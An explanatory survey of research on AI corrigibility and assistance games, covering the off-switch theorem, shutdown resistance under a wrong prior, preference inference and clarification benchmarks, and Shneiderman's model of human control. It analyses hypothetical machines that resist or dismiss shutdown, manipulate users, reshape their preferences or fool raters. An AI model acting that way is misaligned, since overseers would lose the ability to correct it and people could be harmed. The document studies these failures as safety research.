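If the assistant always asks, a person with version 1.0 expects an average payoff of −1 and refuses, while a person with version 2.0 expects +2 and agrees. The expected value of this policy is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code, which yields (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The best policy therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the person is rational and both players want the same thing.

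Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can safely make every decision. In the original off-switch theorem, the person is that side. When neither side knows everything relevant that the other knows, giving the person more information can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the machine always asks a person who sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person can see the whole number, the machine's best policy is to run one type of code without asking, and the expected value rises from 1 to 4/3.

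To fix this, the assistant could tell the person what it knows. If it reports the type of code and leaves the decision to the person, the code runs only when it fits, and the expected value is (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2, the best result. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant able to report its whole observation can always defer without lowering the expected value. This is not guaranteed when the assistant can report only part of what it observes. They constructed games in which adding one possible message makes the assistant switch from always asking to almost never asking.

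Partial observability violates an assumption of the theorem, but the remedy works as long as the machine can fully explain itself. A full explanation will be hardest for the machines that worry Russell most, because they may act on more information than anyone could absorb. In the model, the machine is pursuing the right reward, so bypassing the person does no harm on average. But people want an off switch partly in case the machine is pursuing the wrong reward.

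### Should robots obey?

A robot that learns its owner's preferences from orders may eventually serve those preferences better by disobeying some of the orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) analysed a robot that receives an order at every step and chooses whether to follow it. They proved that if the robot's model of the person is correct, acting on its best estimate of the person's preferences does at least as well on average as blind obedience. The best robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. As its estimate improves, it comes closer to following only the orders that are optimal.

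The result changes when the model leaves out something the person cares about. For example, a car's software might model its owner's satisfaction as rising or falling in a straight line with speed. Whatever slope the software estimates, the best speed is then either the slowest or the fastest available. If the owner asks for a speed in between, perhaps because a passenger feels sick, the car will treat the request as a mistake and never comply.

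Milli and colleagues tested this in simulations with ten possible actions and preferences that depended on ten features. Robots whose models left out some of these features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that simply followed orders. When the models included irrelevant features instead, the robots obeyed more than necessary but still learned to do better than blindly obedient ones. They concluded that designers should err on the side of a more complex model.

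They also proposed a test for missing features. The robot always obeys its first ten orders and checks each time whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to the same action. With a good model and one common estimation method, it nearly always should. If it often doesn't, the robot stops relying on inference and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and no worse when none were.

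### Fully updated deference

Even a robot that starts out very unsure will learn. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that this undermines the whole approach, because staying on, finding out what people want, and then doing it is a better option for the machine than being switched off. The essay *updated deference* is the fullest statement of the objection.

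Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, gives the example of a machine that thinks people want the world to contain as many as possible of one item, equally likely to be blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The machine starts making blue paperclips, and somebody rushes to the off switch. This rules out blue paperclips and leaves two possibilities.

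If complete success is worth 1 and making the wrong thing is worth 0, guessing is worth 0.5, and so is making half of each. If people would achieve 0.6 on their own, the machine should let them switch it off, as Russell's theory predicts. But if it can avoid shutdown and find out which thing people want, at a loss of 0.1, that option is worth 0.9, and the machine should resist. A machine that can foresee this has a reason to protect itself before it has learned anything.

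According to the essay, making people's wishes harder to learn also removes the machine's reason to defer. A machine defers because human behaviour is evidence of what is valuable. If that evidence is good, the machine can learn from it until it no longer needs the people. If the evidence runs out first, the machine is left with a fixed, averaged objective.

One of Russell's replies in the 2022 exchange was that the off-switch theorem applies to any action, including "do nothing, keep observing". If there is some chance that observing does harm, perhaps because the machine is blocking a railway line, the machine should propose to observe and let people decide. If observing is certain to be harmless, he saw no problem with it. This reply works if the person never errs, but with a fallible person the calculation at the start of this section applies, and a machine that expects to become nearly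 certain has a reason to avoid even a small risk of mistaken shutdown.

Russell also replied that a machine sure that people want a world full of office supplies must have started with a prior that gave every other possibility zero probability. He said such a prior should never be used, and that the example only repeats the old point about machines with fixed objectives. He added that a small error would be tolerable. If the machine pursued a slightly wrong utility function and gave people 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than without the machine.

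Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when further evidence isn't worth the effort, which can be well before it is certain. He expects that any learning rule people currently know how to write would by then have settled on something far from human values. If somebody did find a perfect rule, nobody would need to switch the machine off, but it still wouldn't allow people to correct the rule.

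According to the blog post, the crux is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell assumes the answer with his figure of 99.9 per cent, because he measures the error by how well people fare once the machine has done its best. A utility function can be nearly right about ordinary situations and badly wrong about the extreme ones that a powerful optimiser would seek out, as the car with one parameter was at the ends of its range. Yudkowsky's claim about every known learning rule, however, is a prediction, and the exchange contains no proof of it. His argument does show that uncertainty gives temporary protection, which must last until the machine's model is good enough to do without it.

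### When the prior is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that this protection can easily fail. In the paper's game, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50, so the machine should find out which before it acts.

Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty machine calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person tells it about θ. In 5 per cent of cases the machine is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. Even if the person gained 2 in every other case, the expected value would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6, and the person would do better with no machine.

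An off switch doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it. The faulty machine is still uncertain about θ, but it concludes that it should continue under either possible value, so it dismisses the shutdown order as a human mistake. The main lesson of the example is that uncertainty leads to deference only if it covers what the designers got wrong.

Carey then tried several fixes. Hard-coding the machine to obey the shutdown order raises the expected value to 0.9, but only until the machine finds a path that avoids the place where the switch works. A large reward for shutting down fails as it did with the coffee robot, because the healthy machine shuts down too. Rewarding the machine with exactly what it would lose by shutting down makes its behaviour depend on minor details, such as whether it could reuse the switch's parts. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that is simple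 enough to verify rigorously and works even when the rest of the program contains large errors. He thinks designers could build this into an assistance game, provided the machine has no incentive to remove the module.

The usual reply to Carey is that the machine should have a broader prior, in line with Milli and colleagues' advice to include extra features. He answers that reasoning about all possible worlds and values is intractable, so real designers will use shortcuts, and any shortcut may leave out the truth. He also doesn't think their test for missing features would catch everything. A machine that couldn't tell two different actions apart might record that it had predicted the person perfectly and then perform the worse action every time.

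A robot can be impossible to correct even when its prior includes the truth. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac calculated that the block-building robot that doesn't expect to be taught can't be corrected if it initially gives the shape the person wants a probability below one third. Expecting to be taught fixes this only if the right shape is among those the robot considers.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves an impossibility result for machines that only maximise expected reward under uncertainty. The result assumes that the machine can tamper with its reward and gain by doing so, which a properly built assistance game rules out. It also assumes that the reward is positive in some states that people regard as catastrophic, which could easily be true in an assistance game with a misspecified reward function.

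*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) shows that a machine in an assistance game can be relied on to shut down when it should if it already knows the person's values, controls whether it shuts down, knows everything the person has observed, and never receives an unnecessary shutdown request. These conditions are demanding, and a machine that already knew the person's values would have little need for an off switch.

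Carey and Everitt also distinguish shutting down when it is best for the person from shutting down when told to. A chatbot might manipulate a user into giving the wrong instruction, work out what the user really wants, and do the opposite of what the user said. That produces the right outcome, but if the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would behave the same way and leave the user worse off than if it had shut down. For real control, they require a machine to obey, to keep the person alert to reasons for shutting it down, and never to make itself so indispensable that shutting it down does harm. They concede that the last two requirements refer to the person's true values, which designers don't know.

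All these results undermine the assumption that the prior is accurate. They weaken the case for relying on Russell's theorem, because people want an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake. Russell stated the assumption openly, so the theorem itself isn't refuted.

### Preferences and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observation can correct one kind of error in a model of a person's preferences. Behaviour depends on both what a person wants and how the person turns wants into actions, but an observer sees only the resulting behaviour.

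Russell gives the example of somebody who loses a game of chess. If the machine assumes perfect rationality, it will conclude that the player wanted to lose. If it assumes that people overlook things, it can conclude that the player wanted to win and blundered. It could also suppose that the player has no preferences and moves pieces out of habit. Each theory can fit every move the player ever makes. For any theory that fits, another makes identical predictions by assuming that the player wants the exact opposite and always plans backwards.

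Armstrong and Mindermann write a person's behaviour as *p*(R) = π, where R is the person's reward function, *p* is a "planner" that turns rewards into behaviour, and π is the behaviour. For every R there is some *p* that produces π. They assume the observer already knows π completely, so watching for longer would teach it nothing more. If the observer picks one of the compatible reward functions and maximises it, the loss could be at least half as large as the worst possible.

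Scientists usually choose the simplest of the theories that fit the evidence equally well, but here that makes the problem worse. A theory that attributes no preferences to the chess player needs only a description of the moves, while the sensible theory also needs a list of human weaknesses. The mirror image of the sensible theory is barely more complex than the original, since it only reverses two signs. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the rest, because it depends on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring simplicity.

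The ambiguity extends to the off switch, since a machine using the mirror-image theory would take a press as encouragement.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers must supply "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake. They note that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, which suggests they share such assumptions. Nearly everyone would say the chess player wanted to win, and a designer can build in that assumption. It is harder to say whether somebody who breaks a diet has made a mistake or changed their mind, and in that case the designer's assumption will determine what the machine infers the person wants.

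Assistance games can accommodate this objection because they already contain a model of how people act. But Russell's third principle, that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about preferences, is incomplete. The machine also needs a theory of human error, and it can't determine which theory is right from behaviour alone.

### Are there stable preferences to learn?

Every objection so far has accepted that the person has a utility function, even if the machine can't find it. Some critics deny this. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* doubts that people's values fit on one scale. It also argues that preferences leave out much of what those values mean, that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory doesn't distinguish acceptable from unacceptable preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current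 methods for training language models on people's preferences treat those preferences as uniform and unchanging.

Suppose somebody has to choose between a job abroad and staying near an ailing parent. In an assistance game, one option has a higher value of U, and the machine is uncertain which. If the two options can't be compared, there is no fact about which is higher, but the machine will still calculate an average U for each option and act on the result once it has stopped learning.

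Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes this point against assistance games in particular. He argues that assuming people have a utility function and then estimating it from data is a moral commitment, not a neutral modelling choice, and that the commitment is false. In his view, the objection also applies to machines that keep several objectives separate, because they still have to choose one action. He adds that powerful systems change what values mean. For example, people might now agree to things because they have grown attached to an AI assistant, and a machine trained to obtain consent before such relationships existed may count that as consent.

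Spizzirri argues that the danger begins when a specification stops being revised. Assistance games reduce this danger compared with a reward function written in advance, because the machine keeps learning, but it can choose only among the values of θ that its designers included. Spizzirri accepts fixed specifications for bounded tools that people monitor from outside. For autonomous systems, he proposes machines that develop values through continuing interaction, but admits that nobody knows whether this can work.

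*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that AI systems instead follow norms suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those norms. Part of Russell's argument would still hold. The theorem shows that it is useful to consult somebody who knows U better than you do, and U could measure how well an action fits the norms of a role. A machine unsure of those norms would therefore still have reason to ask. The claim that satisfying preferences is the machine's only purpose would no longer hold. Both approaches also face the problem of how to settle conflicts among the people affected.

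Russell himself raises the difficulty that preferences change. Newborn babies don't have the preferences of adults, so people must acquire them, and he suspects they do so partly by adopting preferences that would explain the behaviour of those around them. He asks whether the machine should help the person who exists in 2022, the one who will exist in 2035, or some average of the two. The standard assistance game can't settle this, because θ, which represents the person's preferences, stays the same throughout.

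The choice matters because a machine can influence the later person. Suppose somebody in 2022 values a demanding career, and the machine's help with it is worth 6 units to them. The machine could instead gradually turn them into somebody who, by 2035, is content to watch videos all day and rates that life at 10. The person of 2022 would rate it at −5. The machine should bring about the change if it serves the person of 2035, but not if it serves the person of 2022. Russell warns that a machine could subtly mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and compares this to the way propaganda leads people to accept existing power structures.

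Deference offers little protection here. The machine could ask permission at every stage, and each time the person would be a little readier to agree. By 2035 the off switch would still work, but the person would not want to press it. In 2022, Russell listed this among the problems his approach had yet to solve.

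## Has preference uncertainty been built into working systems?

For almost a decade after Russell and his colleagues published the mathematics of assistance games, researchers solved these games only in very small worlds. These were typically two-dimensional grids with ten or fewer possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Larger games were too hard because planning over beliefs about what the person wants becomes intractable as the number of possible goals grows, and because the machine also needs a realistic model of the person.

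Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, tackled both difficulties in a much larger game.

### A building assistant in Minecraft

In their game, a person and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The person sees the plan of the house as a transparent overlay, but the assistant sees only the blocks and the person's actions. The plans came from houses that participants in an earlier study had built, and the researchers kept some back for testing. They estimate that there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

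Both players gain 1 for a correct block and lose 1 for a wrong one. An assistant that is 30 per cent sure a block belongs somewhere therefore expects 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 from placing it, while one that is 80 per cent sure expects 0.6. Some jobs, like digging out the foundation, require little knowledge of the plan, but adding decorations requires a lot.

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method of learning by trial and error. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped a little, but the researchers warn that such an assistant might have reason to get in the person's way so it could place the blocks itself.

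Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules and what counts as winning. An assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor which house they want, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate four things:

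- which action the assistant should take;
- how much reward is still to come;
- how likely each block type is at each position in the finished house;
- what the person will do next.

Before each move, the assistant simulates many possible futures. It tries a promising action, samples a human response from its predictions, and works out which blocks would result. It scores the result by its average reward across the houses the person might want. When it reaches a situation it hasn't examined before, it adds the network's estimate of future reward and uses the total to update the values of the actions that led there. After many simulations, it favours the action it has tried most often. Training moves the network's suggested actions towards those chosen through simulation, and its predictions towards what the person did and the house they wanted.

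The block probabilities approximate the belief in an assistance game, and they change as the person acts. When the assistant built some walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

Over 1,000 test games with a simulated person, AssistanceZero did much better than the best version of PPO:

| Assistant | Share of the house finished | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
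|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Switching off the search after training made no difference, because the network had already learned to act as the search would.

These results depend on how realistic the simulated person is, so the researchers compared eight models of people. Two were efficient planners that finished at least 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42 per cent. Models that imitated 18 recorded sessions with five people predicted single actions far better, but their small errors accumulated and they finished at most 18 per cent. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with search and finished 44 per cent. Assistants trained with the efficient planners performed worst when paired with the other simulated people, so assuming that people are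 rational, as the off-switch theorem does for simplicity, made the assistants less helpful here.

Using the chosen model, the researchers compared AssistanceZero with two assistants built more like ordinary language models. The first predicted what the person would do next and did it, as code-completion software does. The second also learned to imitate a human expert who had worked as an assistant. The simulated person needed 245 actions when working alone, 240 with the first assistant, 241 with the second and 179 with AssistanceZero.

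Finally, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

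The study is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant in a world with far too many possible goals to list. It doesn't test the safety argument much. The machine's prior was about right, because the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses. The plan never changed during a game, and nobody tried to switch the assistant off.

### What the 2026 proofs guarantee

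AssistanceZero comes with no proof that it finds a good solution. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., July 2026) presents the first efficient learning methods with such a proof. Russell and Jordan are both co-authors, so two of the critics from 2019 have worked together on Russell's model.

In their version, a person and an assistant play T rounds. In each round the person has some preference and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The researchers measure success by regret:

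regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of strategies) − (total reward obtained)

They set α to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, and prove that regret grows roughly as T^(3/4). Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and falls to 0.01 per round after 100 million. In the long run, the pair therefore earns on average at least 63 per cent of what the best fixed strategies would have earned. If the two agree beforehand on a code for announcing changes of strategy, regret grows only as √T, which is 100 after 10,000 rounds. No efficient method can guarantee more than 63 per cent unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

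With ten possible preferences and five actions each, a person and an assistant have 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, possible pairs of strategies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid searching them all by treating the assistant's strategy as a menu with one response to each human action, from which the person picks the most useful entry. A new entry helps less when the menu already has others, and mathematicians have efficient approximate methods for problems with such diminishing returns. For the two to learn separately, the person has to change strategy rarely and the assistant has to adapt quickly.

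The assumptions are strong. In the original assistance game the machine is never given the reward, but here it receives the exact value after every round, as if the person gave a perfectly accurate rating each time. The person also has to follow a prescribed learning algorithm. Preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what the machine has done. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a machine that gradually makes people easier to please. The researchers also prove fundamental limits on learning when preferences can react to earlier rounds.

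Also in July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac published an exact solution for tasks like block-building. It covers only games they call "action-separable", in which signals are free and unambiguous. Their algorithm first checks whether a game qualifies. For games that do, the computation grows only with the number of goals times the number of actions on each side. With ten goals and five actions on each side, there are 250 combinations, while the general method had to choose among nearly ten million rules for the person at every step.

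The proof assumes that the person always takes the best action, however small its advantage. In the block-building example, a person who wants the second shape can do better by starting with the top block. At the noise level the researchers use in their graphs, this gains 0.44 of a correct block if the robot initially gives the first shape a probability of 0.2, but only 0.017 of a block if that probability is 0.01. A perfectly rational person would still act on the smaller advantage, but a real one might not notice it. The researchers tested the method only by calculation.

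Both papers also assume that the person and the machine want the same thing. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for a system that teaches people to fly racing drones. A learner who wants good laps now will accept all the help available, but a coach should sometimes hold back. The researchers therefore designed the coach around how well the learner would fly alone. Russell could reply that a person's preferences over whole futures include becoming a good pilot. The machine would then have to infer that wish from someone who keeps accepting more help.

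### Training on human ratings

Most language-model assistants instead learned what people want through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) outlines. Developers first train the model to imitate good replies. People then rank alternative replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more probable while limiting how far the language model can change. A common variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the rankings.

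The ratings are human behaviour, so RLHF follows Russell's third principle during training. But it builds the reward from other people's judgements and fixes it before the user types anything. After training, the language model doesn't use the reward model to work out what this user wants. If nothing else happened, RLHF would clearly belong to the standard model.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) notes that developers typically reward a whole reply or turn. This can discourage questions. Suppose somebody asks an assistant to book a table for "next Friday", and 70 per cent of people who say that mean the Friday of the following week. If a correct booking scores 1 and a wrong one 0, guessing that date scores 0.7 on average. A rater who sees only one reply might give a question 0.5, because it hasn't booked anything. But over the whole conversation,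 asking leads to the right booking every time, and scores 0.9 if 0.1 is deducted for the inconvenience to the user.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages clarifying questions and hedged answers, and that it rewards a model for fooling its raters. An assistance game removes the incentive to fool raters for the same reason that it removes the incentive to seize a reward button.

However, a language model still receives a lot of information about the user's preferences while it is running. The user makes a request, rejects a draft, mentions a deadline or answers a question, and the next reply changes in response. The model may therefore be inferring what the user wants, even though no part of the program is labelled as a belief. Similarly, AssistanceZero kept its performance without search, so a network can learn to act well under uncertainty without carrying out the calculation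 each time.

So the design of today's assistants doesn't settle whether they fit Russell's model, and their behaviour is better evidence. A machine that acts on its uncertainty should weigh the stakes against the user's time when deciding whether to ask, as in the off-switch game. It should ask less often when the user can easily correct the result, and not at all when no answer would change what it does. A model that has merely learned to ask questions as polite assistants do wouldn't necessarily follow this pattern.

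Laidlaw and colleagues sketch, as future work, how developers could train for the pattern directly. Each message would count as an action, and a written task description would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge, so the assistant would be rewarded for fixing bugs the user never noticed.

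In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a programming assistant to increase what its user could go on to achieve, without using ratings or explicitly guessing the user's goal. This is much like Russell's robot that unlocks a door without knowing whether anyone wants to leave. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred the assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time, although it made 38 per cent fewer suggestions.

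### Incomplete instructions

Language models seldom ask for clarification unprompted. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) cites earlier findings that they usually leave it to people to repair misunderstandings. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes this to training, which mostly teaches models to answer. It adds that even the examples meant to teach clarification tend to reward questions for being fluent rather than for reducing uncertainty.

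Models do benefit from asking when somebody tells them to. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 programming tasks from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The model received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client who knew the full requirements. Then it had to write the software without further help. The researchers compared three conditions for two of the models:

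| Model | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The figures are the share of tasks on which the software passed every test. Some of the gain probably comes from details nobody could guess, such as how the client wanted to start the program. The models still failed to get, or to use, much of what the client could have told them. The best of the nine models in the main comparison, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67 per cent after asking questions. The instructions required the models to ask for clarification, so the experiment measures how well they ask but not whether they would have chosen to ask.

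Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer either. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined 100 records of people working with programming agents and found that 56 per cent of first instructions left out something the task turned out to require. The agent could have inferred about half of the useful later additions from the project itself. In the paper's main example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so an agent that follows the instruction will charge customers twice.

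The researchers built 64 tasks of this kind, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from files or by running the program. Given the full specification, the eight strongest models met all five requirements on their first attempt in 61 to 83 per cent of tasks. With the partial instruction, their success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points, even though they were prompted to treat instructions as evidence and ask when necessary. That prompt did help, since the same models met fewer requirements when prompted to follow the instruction literally.

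Liu and colleagues then examined 100 failed runs. In 25, the agent had replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In 21, it had run a check that showed the fault but never fixed the fault, and in 10 it had acted on the owner's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it. These agents often failed to use the evidence available to them, whereas Russell's argument about the neat pile of papers assumed that a machine would infer people's wishes from their surroundings.

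### Calculated questions and imitated ones

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) describes REVOIR, a language-model assistant built around an explicit assistance game. REVOIR has a language model list several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the answers to a possible question, estimates how good its next action would be after each one, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting at once. The earlier route planner used the same method to decide whether to ask about the plane, but REVOIR gets the possibilities and their values from a language model.

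In one test, AI assistants did household tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the hidden preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about six percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked.

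A second test used ambiguous factual questions. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR relied on those corrections and needed fewer questions and corrections in total than any other method using the same small language model. Ordinary reasoning models asked very few questions, and even fewer when the researchers gave them more time to think. They seem to have used the extra time to improve their answer to whatever question they assumed the user had asked.

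This is fairly direct evidence that ordinary assistants don't weigh questions as an agent in an assistance game would, at least in these tasks. REVOIR's advantage is less certain with real users, because language models played the users in both tests. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, and its probabilities come from a language model's judgements. If those judgements are overconfident, REVOIR will stop asking too early, as the overconfident robot in the off-switch game stops deferring to the human.

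Other researchers try to train good judgement into the model itself. *CLAIM* (2026) asks several language models the same question, measures how much their answers differ, and uses the result to choose which questions become training examples of asking for clarification. This measures real uncertainty, but it does so before deployment, and the finished model might learn only to recognise ambiguous questions. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) comes closer to acting on uncertainty. It puts numerical penalties in the prompt and trains one model to adjust its behaviour to them, so that it can ask freely when the penalty for a question is low and sparingly when it is high.

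An explicit belief about what someone wants also has to include the right possibility. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, let the list of goals change during a conversation, because somebody who asks for cake ingredients may only later specify a vanilla cake for 12 without dairy. They separately tested the ranking step, which compares candidates in pairs, on 30 multiple-choice questions. It picked the right answer every time that answer was among the candidates. When the language model had to generate the candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33 per cent, slightly below the 37 per cent a model achieved by answering directly.

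## How can a system be highly automated and still under human control?

In an assistance game, the machine decides when to consult a person. Shneiderman wants designers to give people controls they can use whenever they choose, so that human control doesn't depend on the machine's judgement. He argued for this in 1997 in public debates with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes wanted software agents that would take the initiative because they knew the user's interests, while Shneiderman wanted software that users could understand and direct.

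Shneiderman's case against autonomy as a goal is partly practical. People have to work harder to monitor a machine when they aren't sure what it will do, so a more autonomous machine can make the overall result worse. He also cites the roboticist Robin Murphy's "law" that robots always fall short of the autonomy their designers aimed for, and that this leaves people without good ways to work with them when something goes wrong. His other argument is that people need to be able to anticipate what a machine will do if they are to answer for what happens when they use it.

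### The ten levels and their trade-off

Shneiderman thinks that designers came to see human control and automation as opposites partly because of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which in full runs:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
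| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 1 | Offers no help |

For a single decision, it is hard to automate more of the work without reducing human control. Suppose a bank's computer looks for fraudulent card payments. At level 5, it blocks a suspicious payment only if a clerk approves. At level 6, it blocks the payment unless the clerk objects within a minute. At level 7, it blocks the payment and then notifies the clerk, who can no longer prevent it.

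But most products make many decisions, and designers can automate some of them and leave others to the user. In an interview published by The Next Web (2022), Shneiderman said the scale "keeps alive the misguided idea that it is a zero-sum game", and gave phone cameras and navigation as counterexamples. A navigation app calculates the routes, and the driver picks one. This allows both high automation and high control because the app and the driver decide different things. The example doesn't show that a single decision can be both fully automatic and fully under a person's control.

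Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels of the scale more seriously than expected. In the same year, he and two colleagues divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Shneiderman thinks this refinement still treats full autonomy as the goal. He admits that he printed the one-dimensional version in his own textbook.

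### The two-dimensional framework

Shneiderman's alternative is a chart with automation on the horizontal axis and human control on the vertical axis. The bottom left, where both are low, contains simple devices such as clocks and mousetraps. It also contains land mines, so a device can be dangerous without much automation.

In the top left, people do nearly everything themselves because doing so is the point of the activity. Shneiderman's examples include riding a bicycle, playing the piano and baking. A pianist might use software to practise, but having a machine play the piece would defeat the purpose.

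Shneiderman accepts full computer control in the bottom-right region. Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and implanted defibrillators have to act before anyone could intervene. Since nobody can correct these devices in the moment, he requires very careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring once they are in wide use. He also puts defensive weapons in this region, but wrote in a 2021 essay that no weapons system should be fully autonomous, even where the case for autonomy in defence is strong.

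He thinks designers should usually aim for the top right, where automation and human control are both high, especially for complex tasks that nobody understands well. A task's position can change as people learn more about it. Once engineers have standardised the setting, as they have with lift shafts, a computer can safely take over more of the work.

Shneiderman marks danger zones at two edges of the chart. Excessive automation is at the far right, where he puts the Boeing 737 MAX. Excessive human control is at the top, where people are free to make deadly mistakes that a machine could have prevented. He approves of many devices that overrule their users:

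- a breath-test lock that stops a drunk driver from starting the car;
- a train control system that prevents drivers from taking curves too fast;
- a lock that keeps an aircraft's reverse thrusters off until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground;
- an oven door that won't open above 600°F (about 315°C) during self-cleaning.

Shneiderman doesn't want to maximise the user's control. An oven lock replaces the cook's decision with one an engineer made years earlier. Shneiderman's proposals for cars go further. He expects drivers to need less control eventually, as regional centres modelled on air-traffic control manage the flow of thousands of vehicles. People would still control the system, but often they would not be the drivers.

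### Four ways to deliver morphine

Shneiderman's most detailed example is pain relief for patients who have had surgery or are seriously ill. He describes a design for each region of the chart:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and fixed limits prevent an overdose | The patient squeezes a trigger, the machine chooses a suitable dose, and clinicians monitor the pumps |
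| **Low human control** | A drip bag delivers a fixed amount | A machine varies the dose by time of day, activity and readings from body sensors |

The automatic machine in the bottom right has plenty of data, but its sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. The patient supplies that information by using the trigger. Like the person in the off-switch game, the patient has information the machine lacks about the value of an action.

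A trigger alone would let patients overdose, so the design in the top left also has two limits. A lockout period, typically 6 to 10 minutes, prevents a sudden overdose because further squeezes do nothing until it ends. A cap on the total dose over 1 to 4 hours prevents a gradual overdose. If each squeeze delivers one unit, the lockout is 10 minutes and the cap is 16 units in 4 hours, a patient who squeezes as often as possible gets the sixteenth unit after 150 minutes and then nothing for another 90. Without the cap, the patient would receive 24 units in the same 4 hours.

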